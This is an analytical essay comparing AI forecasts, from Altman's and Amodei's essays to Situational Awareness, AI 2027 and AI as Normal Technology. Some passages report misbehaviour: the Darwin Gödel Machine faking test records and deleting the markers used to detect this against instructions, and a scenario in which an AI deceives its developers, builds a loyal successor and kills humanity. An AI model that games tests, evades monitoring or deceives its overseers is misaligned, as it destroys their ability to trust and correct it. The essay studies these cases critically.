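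Most of Barkett's quotations are accurate. Some of the mistakes are trivial. Barkett misquotes Amodei's 2024 phrase "essentially religious terms" as "quasi-religious" and says he names Anthropic twice in the body of the essay, when he names it three times. Other mistakes matter more because they make the essay look less careful than it is.

Barkett criticises Amodei for a range of speed-ups from 10 to 1,000 times and quotes the words "maybe 1000x", which do not appear in the essay. Amodei's main guess is 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate. The most extreme possibility he considers is 1,000 years of progress in the same period, or 100 to 200 times the normal rate.

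Barkett's quotation of this passage also stops just before Amodei writes that he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year", and it omits his reasons, which are that experiments take time and that some cannot start until others have finished. Amodei's doubt meets one of Barkett's tests of a genuine qualification, because it narrows the claims that follow.

According to Barkett, Amodei predicts that AGI will bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. But Amodei presents this as an optimistic possibility that would be very difficult to achieve, and writes that he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace".

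Barkett also writes that neither essay mentions competitors. Amodei doesn't name Google DeepMind, but he calls its protein-structure program AlphaFold perhaps the most powerful existing example of AI transforming biology, and he dedicates the essay to the winners of the Nobel Prize it earned. This praise for a competitor's work seems hard to reconcile with an attempt to make Anthropic look indispensable.

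The first operation is mostly missing from Altman's writing, since he never disclaims the role of prophet. Barkett's only example is a passage conceding that AI brings serious challenges, which belongs under the third operation. That passage is also not Altman's "single concession to risk", because Barkett later quotes another about jobs.

Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes a passage that Barkett doesn't, and it is better evidence for the fourth operation. Altman warns that without enough infrastructure, people will fight wars over AI and it will become "mostly a tool for rich people". His remedy is cheap, abundant computing, which requires a lot of energy and chips. OpenAI was trying to raise money for those things, so a reader who accepts the warning has a humanitarian reason to want the company to get them.

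Amodei also claims inevitability more plainly than Barkett's examples suggest. He writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", unless the risks derail everything, and that "powerful market forces" drive it. This supports Barkett's claim that Amodei treats AI's arrival as settled, but counts against the claim that he hides the commercial causes.

### Does similar rhetoric come from a similar position?

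One person's reading of two texts is a narrow basis for a claim about institutions, even if every quotation is accurate. Altman and Amodei worked together at OpenAI until 2020 and draw on the same research into what happens when developers make models larger. Amodei published second and could have borrowed from Altman. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, but thinks they cannot explain all of it.

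In 2001 Kurzweil presented accelerating technology as a continuation of biological evolution, although he ran no frontier lab. People can therefore appeal to inevitability without running a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, though running one may make the appeal more tempting.

Barkett limits the argument to companies at the technical frontier that emphasise safety, speak to policymakers and make claims about the future of civilisation. In Barkett's view, no company besides Altman's and Amodei's fits, which leaves no other case that could contradict the conclusion. Making claims about the future of civilisation is also part of what the argument is supposed to explain. In a stronger test, several readers would look for the four operations in essays by heads of other technology companies and by people with no company, without knowing who wrote each essay.

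A simpler explanation is that the essays are messages to investors and regulators. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether Altman wanted to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion, though he also considered that Altman might be preparing to launch a new model or just had some free time. OpenAI announced that the round had closed nine days after the essay. The timing fits, but frontier labs raise money so often that almost any essay would appear close to a funding round. Amodei does make a direct request to governments in his essay, calling for a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of chips and block or delay its adversaries' access to them.

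Barkett replies that this reading is "not wrong" but incomplete, because it assumes that the companies' interests exist before anyone writes about them. In Barkett's account, an essay about the future of civilisation also helps create the role of authorised steward of humanity's future, and only someone in that role has the interests the essay seems to express. If so, requiring companies to disclose their commercial interests would not be enough to weaken their authority.

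To support this reply, Barkett would have to show that the essays led audiences to give the two men more authority, but the study has no data on readers. Both men already had considerable authority, having signed the 2023 statement on extinction that Ursula von der Leyen quoted to the European Parliament.

The few published reactions offer the theory mixed support at best. Continuations' *Machina Deus* dismisses the numbers and footnotes in Amodei's essay as a "veneer of rational argument" over a longing for submission. A 2025 article in the National Catholic Reporter groups him with people who expect a kind of technological apocalypse, despite his objection to religious language. At least some readers, then, remained critical despite the disclaimer. These readers are professional commentators, and investors or officials may have reacted differently.

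Both men may also believe what they write and have evidence for it. Amodei was among the first researchers to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Both men could see unreleased models. In 2024 Amodei thought "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, and his definition included proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. AI systems can now do both, although it is harder to say whether they are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which his definition also requires.

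His evidence for the medical forecasts is weaker. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He infers that a much larger number of talented researchers would make such discoveries ten times as fast. His examples support this, but he chose them with hindsight, and they leave out promising ideas that failed after years of work.

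Barkett suggests that figures like these draw readers into technical details and away from asking whether the whole framework is sound. The figures also let readers find mistakes. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. He thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible, but a 95% reduction would take about 148 years at 2% a year. So even if AI compresses a century of research into a decade, his forecast depends on treatments improving faster than the trend he cites.

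The essays may be similar partly because Altman and Amodei had seen the same evidence. That doesn't rule out self-interest, since people can sincerely believe a forecast that also helps their company.

### Altman declares that the takeoff has started

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), published on 10 June, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kurzweil had used a black hole's event horizon to illustrate how hard it is to see the future. Nothing that crosses the horizon can turn back, so Altman's use of the image suggests that the change is already irreversible. He does not disclaim the prophet's role, so the first operation is missing again.

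In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman describes a "long arc of exponential technological progress" that looks vertical when you look forward and flat when you look back, but is "one smooth curve". Kelly had made nearly the same observation as an objection to Kurzweil, but Altman uses it to reassure readers that people will adapt.

Altman's evidence supports a much weaker claim than his opening line. He says scientists have told him that AI makes them two or three times as productive, and adds that better tools will help build better AI. He concedes that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without help, and calls it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". This is RSI in the broad sense, with people still doing much of the work. A smooth exponential curve also corresponds to the p = 1 case, in which growth continues at a constant percentage rate without a takeoff. A takeoff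 would require something like his hypothetical scenario in which AI does a decade's worth of research in a year or a month.

Programs that modify themselves existed by then. Fortune (2025) compared the essay with research on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that rewrites its own code, though not the language model it runs on. The program faked records of software tests. When the researchers tried to correct this, it sometimes removed the markers they were using to detect the fakery, against explicit instructions. They caught the removals easily because they could see every change. The experiment makes a modest form of self-improvement more credible, but gives little reason to expect it to be gentle.

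Altman discusses risks in a short passage near the end, much as Barkett would predict. He plans to solve the alignment problem, meaning to ensure that AI systems reliably act on what people really want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Taken literally, this order commits OpenAI to holding superintelligence back until it has solved alignment, but he gives no test for deciding when that has happened and no plan in case the effort fails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his views but complained that he was trying to convince readers everything would be fine when the default was the opposite.

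The fourth operation fails because it depends on keeping the company out of view, and Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". He also writes that the whole industry, not just OpenAI, is building "a brain for the world", and that no single company should control it.

### Amodei rejects quasi-religious thinking

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) turned from AI's benefits to its dangers. The January essay covers AI systems that act against people, terrorists with biological weapons, governments or companies that seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very fast progress.

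The first operation fits this essay best. Amodei rejects "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons. Yet he describes a "rite of passage" that will test humanity, writes that it "needs to wake up", and ends with "We have no time to lose." He says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", but soon says there is a "very strong chance" that powerful AI will arrive within a few years.

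Because Amodei is uncertain about the danger, he wants governments to start with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and to add stricter rules only if stronger evidence of danger appears.

He also uses the distinction against rivals for the public's attention. He writes that some of the "least sensible voices" called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He names nobody, but MIRI's call for a halt is an obvious candidate. He does answer the argument behind such calls, that training will inevitably teach AI systems to seek power. He reports that research at Anthropic has found models to be psychologically more complex than this argument assumes, with many humanlike motives rather than a single goal.

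He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories turn out to be wrong. His experience with real models is a good reason to listen to him about their behaviour. But a general rule of deferring to people who build AI would leave judgement of the frontier labs mostly to their own employees.

Amodei makes the strongest claim of inevitability in the four essays. He writes that AI's creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor" and that stopping or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable". Barkett argues that such claims work in the 2024 essays because alternatives "simply do not appear", but that account doesn't fit this essay. Amodei discusses the alternative and gives reasons against it, each of which readers can dispute: other companies would carry on, authoritarian states would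 too, and nobody could enforce an agreement. Running a frontier lab didn't force him to keep this view, since he called for AI companies to pace their work in two essays later that year.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejected the idea of an instant "Singularity" and discussed AI building better AI in a footnote. He expected it to happen but thought slow experiments and other obstacles would limit its effect on the rest of science. By 2026, AI self-improvement was one of his main reasons for urgency. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work, and that in as little as one or two years one generation of models might build the next without human help. His evidence was largely what he had seen inside the company, which outsiders could not check.

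Amodei ends this essay with hope and thinks humanity's odds are good, but most of the text is about the dangers, and he proposes laws, taxes and technical defences against them. The essay therefore does not fit Barkett's third operation, in which the author concedes problems on the way to a happy ending.

The fourth also fails in its original form, because Amodei mentions Anthropic throughout. He reports that its valuation rose more than sixfold in a year. He lists AI companies among those that might misuse AI to seize power, though he finds this "somewhat awkward", and he supports taxes that could fall on them in particular. Both statements run against his commercial interest, which makes them more credible than his praise of Anthropic's safety work.

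If powerful AI is inevitable and others would build it "nearly as fast", as Amodei argues, the world does not need Anthropic to get it. The case for the company has to be that it behaves better than whoever would take its place. As evidence, Amodei cites filters that block help with biological weapons and account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He also cites Anthropic's support for disclosure laws in California and New York, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption makes it harder to argue that Anthropic backed the laws to burden small competitors.

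Amodei calls blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools to China perhaps the most important single action available, because it would delay an authoritarian government's progress towards powerful AI. He does not mention Anthropic's commercial interest in the policy, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

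## Two forecasts from outside the companies, Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both men were former OpenAI employees, so they could offer an insider's knowledge without speaking for a company. Dario Amodei can also report what he sees inside Anthropic, but he sells its products. The two long forecasts give far more dates, quantities and intermediate steps than the essays by Altman and Amodei.

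### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated top of his class at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak.

In the introduction, Aschenbrenner (2024) says he has found himself among a small group of people who understand what is coming. He describes them as the smartest people he has ever met and says that others called them crazy, but that they "trusted the trendlines" and were right about the past few years. He then writes, "Let me tell you what we see." Readers can't check how many of the group's forecasts failed, so he is asking for their trust. The next chapter requires less trust because it relies on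 trends that other people can measure.

The unit of the forecast is the order of magnitude, or OOM, which is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner adds up growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, it adds one OOM, just as buying ten times as many chips would. In the abstract for a talk he gave at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024), he puts growth in computing power at about 0.5 OOMs a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at about the same. Over the four years from the end of 2023 to the end of 2027, that gives:

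(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times as much effective compute

A third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", is harder to measure. It means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work on a long task as an agent.

In the last step of his argument, Aschenbrenner put GPT-2 at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, at that of a clever high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, which he thought made AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

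The sum is easy to check and quite sensitive to its inputs. If each of the two sources adds 0.3 OOMs a year, the total after four years is 2.4 OOMs, or about 250 times as much effective compute. The conversion into school ages is the weakest part of the argument. GPT-4 did well in examinations that few teenagers could pass but failed at tasks that young children manage, so it had no single school age, and the size of the next jump was a matter of judgement.

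That judgement looks better in late 2026 than it did to most readers in 2024, given what AI systems can now do in software and mathematics. A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Situational Awareness*, still places Aschenbrenner's date among the most aggressive forecasts. It compares his date with forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Its author adds that the whole range of forecasts has been moving towards his.

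Aschenbrenner also made predictions about infrastructure, which Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares with later events. He argued that American natural gas was the only practical way to power the largest data centres, despite the big cloud companies' climate pledges. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site. He was less accurate about where companies would build. He asked whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE", expecting the answer no, but OpenAI and its partners then began building a campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

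### From automated researchers to a government project

Aschenbrenner's forecast is that automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, companies can run as many copies as they have chips for, which he estimated could be equivalent to 100 million researchers by 2027. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude a decade. He thought the automated researchers might make that decade of progress in a year or less.

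This is less extravagant than it sounds, because Aschenbrenner was already assuming steep diminishing returns. A leading lab employs at most a few thousand researchers, so the workforce would grow by a factor of tens of thousands while progress became only ten times faster. He acknowledged that computing power for experiments would be scarce, but argued that automated researchers would waste less of it by making fewer mistakes and testing more ideas on a small scale. That is plausible, but he had no measurements of how much they would save. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, adding researchers soon stops helping.

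He also expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect its secrets from Chinese spies and because the country would not leave such power to private executives. The *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which a reader posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this nationalisation and argues that, if it is coming, most current work on regulating AI companies is misdirected.

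Aschenbrenner both predicted the project and recommended it. This makes his argument hard to assess, because an official who accepts that a state-led race is coming has a reason to start one early, which would make the forecast come true. The forecast had not come true by December 2026, when the leading American labs were still commercial companies and Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

### Aschenbrenner's investment fund

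Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essay. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund's first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The trading firm Jane Street also invested.

The fund began with a few hundred million dollars. By the end of May 2026, it had more than $20 billion and had gained over 1,000% since it opened, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* (2026). Its capital later reached $45 billion. The returns earned Aschenbrenner the nickname "Nostradamus of AI".

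Aschenbrenner had forecast enormous demand for AI chips, but his holdings did not simply follow that forecast. Large American investors must report their US-listed shares and options every quarter on a form called a 13F. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists $13.68 billion of positions at the end of March, including $8.46 billion of put options on chip companies, which gain value when the companies' shares fall. The puts could have been a bet on such a fall or insurance against one, and the form does not show which. It also values an option by the shares it covers, which is usually far more than the option cost.

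By July the fund had large bets on memory-chip makers and data-centre companies, and had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows three dollars for every dollar of its own can hold four dollars of shares, so it loses 60% of its capital if those shares fall 15%.

At the end of the month, memory shares fell about 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Rivals who had worked out what the fund owned bet against it. The investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public holdings at more than 10% below the market price. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, another fund that had borrowed heavily to make a few large bets. The fund had about $10 billion left. Aschenbrenner told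 investors that it had lost 67% in the month but was still up 80% for the year, which implies it had been up roughly 445% at the end of June.

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, partly on its stake in the fund (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). The stake had still made money since Jane Street bought it. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry does not necessarily mean anyone is suspected of wrongdoing. The fund said it would cooperate.

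At the end of September, the date of its latest results, the fund was up 88.5% for the year despite losing 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). These figures exclude a further fall in AI shares in October. The holdings on the fund's 13F fell by 92% in one quarter, but Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns that this may not be a retreat. A 13F omits private stakes, foreign shares and cash, and the fund had kept a large private stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner has continued to make forecasts, predicting in his letter to investors that AI labs would have annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027 (Now Finance, 2026).

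The gains are good evidence that Aschenbrenner saw demand for AI hardware before most investors did. They provide little evidence about whether automated researchers would set off an intelligence explosion, because memory chips could become scarce without one. The crash in July doesn't refute the essay either, since a fund with less debt could have held the same shares through it. But the fund gives him a financial interest that affects how to read his forecasts. Although he no longer works for a lab, he owns part of one and gains when other investors come to share his expectations.

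### The authors of AI 2027 and their records

Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) recounts that he had worked on its governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to build AGI might unfold. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company and so risked losing millions of dollars in shares. Taking that risk is strong evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are right.

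Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Lifland and colleagues, admits in its introduction that the earlier story got many things wrong, but credits it with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out intermediate steps), American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million.

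Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting competition run by RAND. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, and had done research at MIRI. Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote their material as a story. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also names Jonas Vollmer, a member of their organisation, the AI Futures Project. Vollmer's investment firm had invested early in Anthropic.

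These are better forecasting credentials than most people who write about the future have. Lifland's ranking comes mainly from questions that competition organisers can settle within months or a few years, so it is good evidence of careful judgement about probabilities but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a process nobody has seen.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its central quantity is the AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. Improvements that would take people twelve months on their own take eight months with a multiplier of 1.5, three months with a multiplier of 4, and about a week with a multiplier of 50.

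In the scenario, the multiplier reaches about 1.5 in early 2026. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and in many copies. The multiplier rises only to about 4, because people still choose which experiments to run and the experiments still need computing power. By September the company has a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments, and the multiplier is around 50. This system designs a better researcher, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

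The jump from 4 to 50 is the most doubtful. It requires AI to acquire "research taste", the judgement to pick experiments worth running, and better choices to make up for limited computing power. *AI 2027* had almost no data on either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results make the jump more plausible but don't establish its size, because research often lacks such answers until much later.

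Late in 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their best system has been deceiving them, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the first, a committee of executives and officials keeps using the system because it fears China. The system builds a successor that is loyal to it, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, and in 2030 they kill humanity with a biological weapon. In the second, the committee shuts the system down and returns to weaker models whose written reasoning people can follow. It solves the technical problem of alignment in time, makes a deal with China and presides over great prosperity. This leaves a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology in history, and AI 2027 does not recommend this path either.

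Adding detail to a scenario can only make it less likely to be right. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Yet psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one. Lifland acknowledged the trade-off between detail and probability on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, because working through specific hypotheses is useful even when each is unlikely.

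The title also caused a problem, because many people who heard nothing else took it for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication it had moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later. The team kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo considered it the single most likely year. Alexander told readers to treat the scenario as one of the faster possibilities, around the 80th percentile.

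### Readers in government and criticism of the model

About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, and Axios' *First look* (2026) repeats this when introducing the group's next proposal, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. This is more access than most think tanks get for a first publication, but it does not establish that the scenario changed what Vance or the senators did.

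The website also offered statistical models in support of the dates, and these drew the most serious criticism. One of them extended the trend in "time horizons", the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes five months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

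The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, however low it starts and whatever task length is required of a superhuman coder. The p = 2 case in the equation for Good's argument behaves the same way. A critic who went through the code in June 2025 objected that the answer depended mostly on this assumption and hardly at all on the data, and that neither theory nor past measurements gave the assumption much support. The authors had also published a graph with a curve that their model did not produce.

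Lifland agreed with some of this and changed the model's description. He and his colleagues defended the shape of the curve by arguing that an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, so a curve that ends in such an AI must reach infinity on some date. This argument is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't justify choosing 10%. In August 2026 the authors conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which time horizon a fully automated programmer would need. They began to rely mostly on other evidence, chiefly how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

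The team had also hired professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch to make their own estimates. They expected superhuman coders to take longer, because of research obstacles, commercial pressures and government intervention. During 2025 the authors gradually moved towards this view. A year after the scenario was published, a FutureSearch forecaster wrote that it had seemed farfetched at the time but that many of its specific predictions now looked "scarily close" to reality.

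### Changing dates and the authors' own scorecards

AI 2027's authors have revised their dates every few months. The milestones in the table differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For example, automating all programming is an earlier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. "Likely" means a probability above one half.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
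| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Revisions are not a fault in themselves, since a forecaster who never changed a date would be ignoring evidence. But they make it important to ask which forecast someone means when they say that *AI 2027* was right.

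The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. It had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. It had predicted $18 billion of annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The gap between the leading American companies was up to two months, not the three to nine months it had expected.

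The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average made the team's forecast look better than it was. Much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and the construction of data centres, while AI's contribution to the speed of research was, by the team's own estimate, only 17% of what the scenario had called for. The objection was fair, because faster research drives the whole scenario. A member of the team replied that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is a reasonable sign that the systems are useful, but an indirect measure of their contribution to research.

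By August the authors estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They judged their account of mid-2026, in which China's government merges its AI projects into one national effort, to be less accurate. The scenario also gave OpenBrain better security than Anthropic and OpenAI had achieved. Three methods of forecasting automated programming gave nearly the same answer, which struck Kokotajlo and made him a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because he chose the inputs to all three. The authors concede in a footnote that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

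In November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Within days the team published a revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the scenario. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also interpreted the findings as putting events several months ahead of the scenario.

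METR's estimate of 1.7 is ahead of the scenario's schedule, even though the scenario had a multiplier of 1.9 for the end of 2026, because the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. METR's estimate covers all progress, including the part that comes from buying more computing power. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half, a multiplier of 1.9 on algorithms speeds up total progress by (1.9 + 1) / 2 = 1.45 times, and reaching 1.7 overall would take a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithms.

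The revision vindicates the story but is uncomfortable for the forecasters. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They had predicted something like it in 2025 but moved away from that prediction when events seemed slower, and their newer, more careful model then badly underestimated its likelihood. They list possible reasons for the failure but reach no firm conclusion.

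The new forecast for 2027 rests on several extrapolations, which put a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. These are only partly independent, since most use data from one company, including some employees' estimates of their own productivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He adds that the labs had been reporting similar speed-ups for months, so anyone who changed their mind only when METR confirmed them had been too slow.

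By then the mood had spread beyond specialists. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the defence publication Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known rival to *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), appeared in the same month. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They used "normal" to mean that AI would change society over decades, through people and institutions that stay in control of it, not that it was unimportant.

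Narayanan and Kapoor separated three processes that forecasts often merge, each with its own speed: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slower still in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, even if the models improved quickly.

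Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that intelligence brings power by itself. They argued that people are weak without tools, and that technology, including AI, has enormously increased what they can do. They therefore expected people with good tools to keep control of AI systems through ordinary audits, access limits and monitoring. So they recommended that governments make society resilient to accidents and misuse, and avoid restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, which would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

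*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree most about the effects of automating AI research. Kokotajlo's team thinks it will speed up everything else, including finding ways around slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow parts are outside the laboratory, where AI can learn only as fast as it gains real-world experience. Self-driving cars, for example, took many years to become reliable because developers had to collect experience on real roads.

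In November 2025 members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that most existing benchmarks would soon stop being useful, and that nobody had solved alignment. They also agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They thought that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should disclose more, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which would be bad.

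After that agreement, much of the dispute was about timing, where the evidence from 2026 has favoured *AI 2027*. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no sign of the obstacles or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's barriers are lowest in an AI lab, where staff build the tools they use, most of the work is software, and failed experiments do not endanger patients. The evidence therefore counts strongly against any claim that AI research must stay slow, but only weakly against the claim that hospitals, courts and building firms will take decades to change.

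Their policy has also become harder to rely on alone. Resilience takes years to build, and they argued for it partly because they expected enough time to do so. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is anywhere near one half, a government has reason to prepare for both forecasts, and the measures in the joint article would make sense under either.

### How well experts and superforecasters have predicted AI

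One way to decide between such forecasts is to defer to people with good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting competitions. They spent months making predictions, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade one another.

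Four of the questions about AI had answers by the summer of 2025. Three were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth was when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

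| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fair to say that both groups made one large mistake about the speed of that advance, and that the experts' mistake was smaller. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

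Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened before and adjust from there. This works well for elections and wars, which have long histories, but badly when the rate of change is itself changing. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament, so the superforecasters' weakness in forecasting AI does not discredit them in general.

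The same people had also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with a median of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. When the institute compared individuals, it found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the short-term results give little reason to trust the AI experts more on extinction. Predicting extinction, like predicting a test score, requires a view about the pace of research, but it also requires views about what goals AI systems will pursue and how governments will respond.

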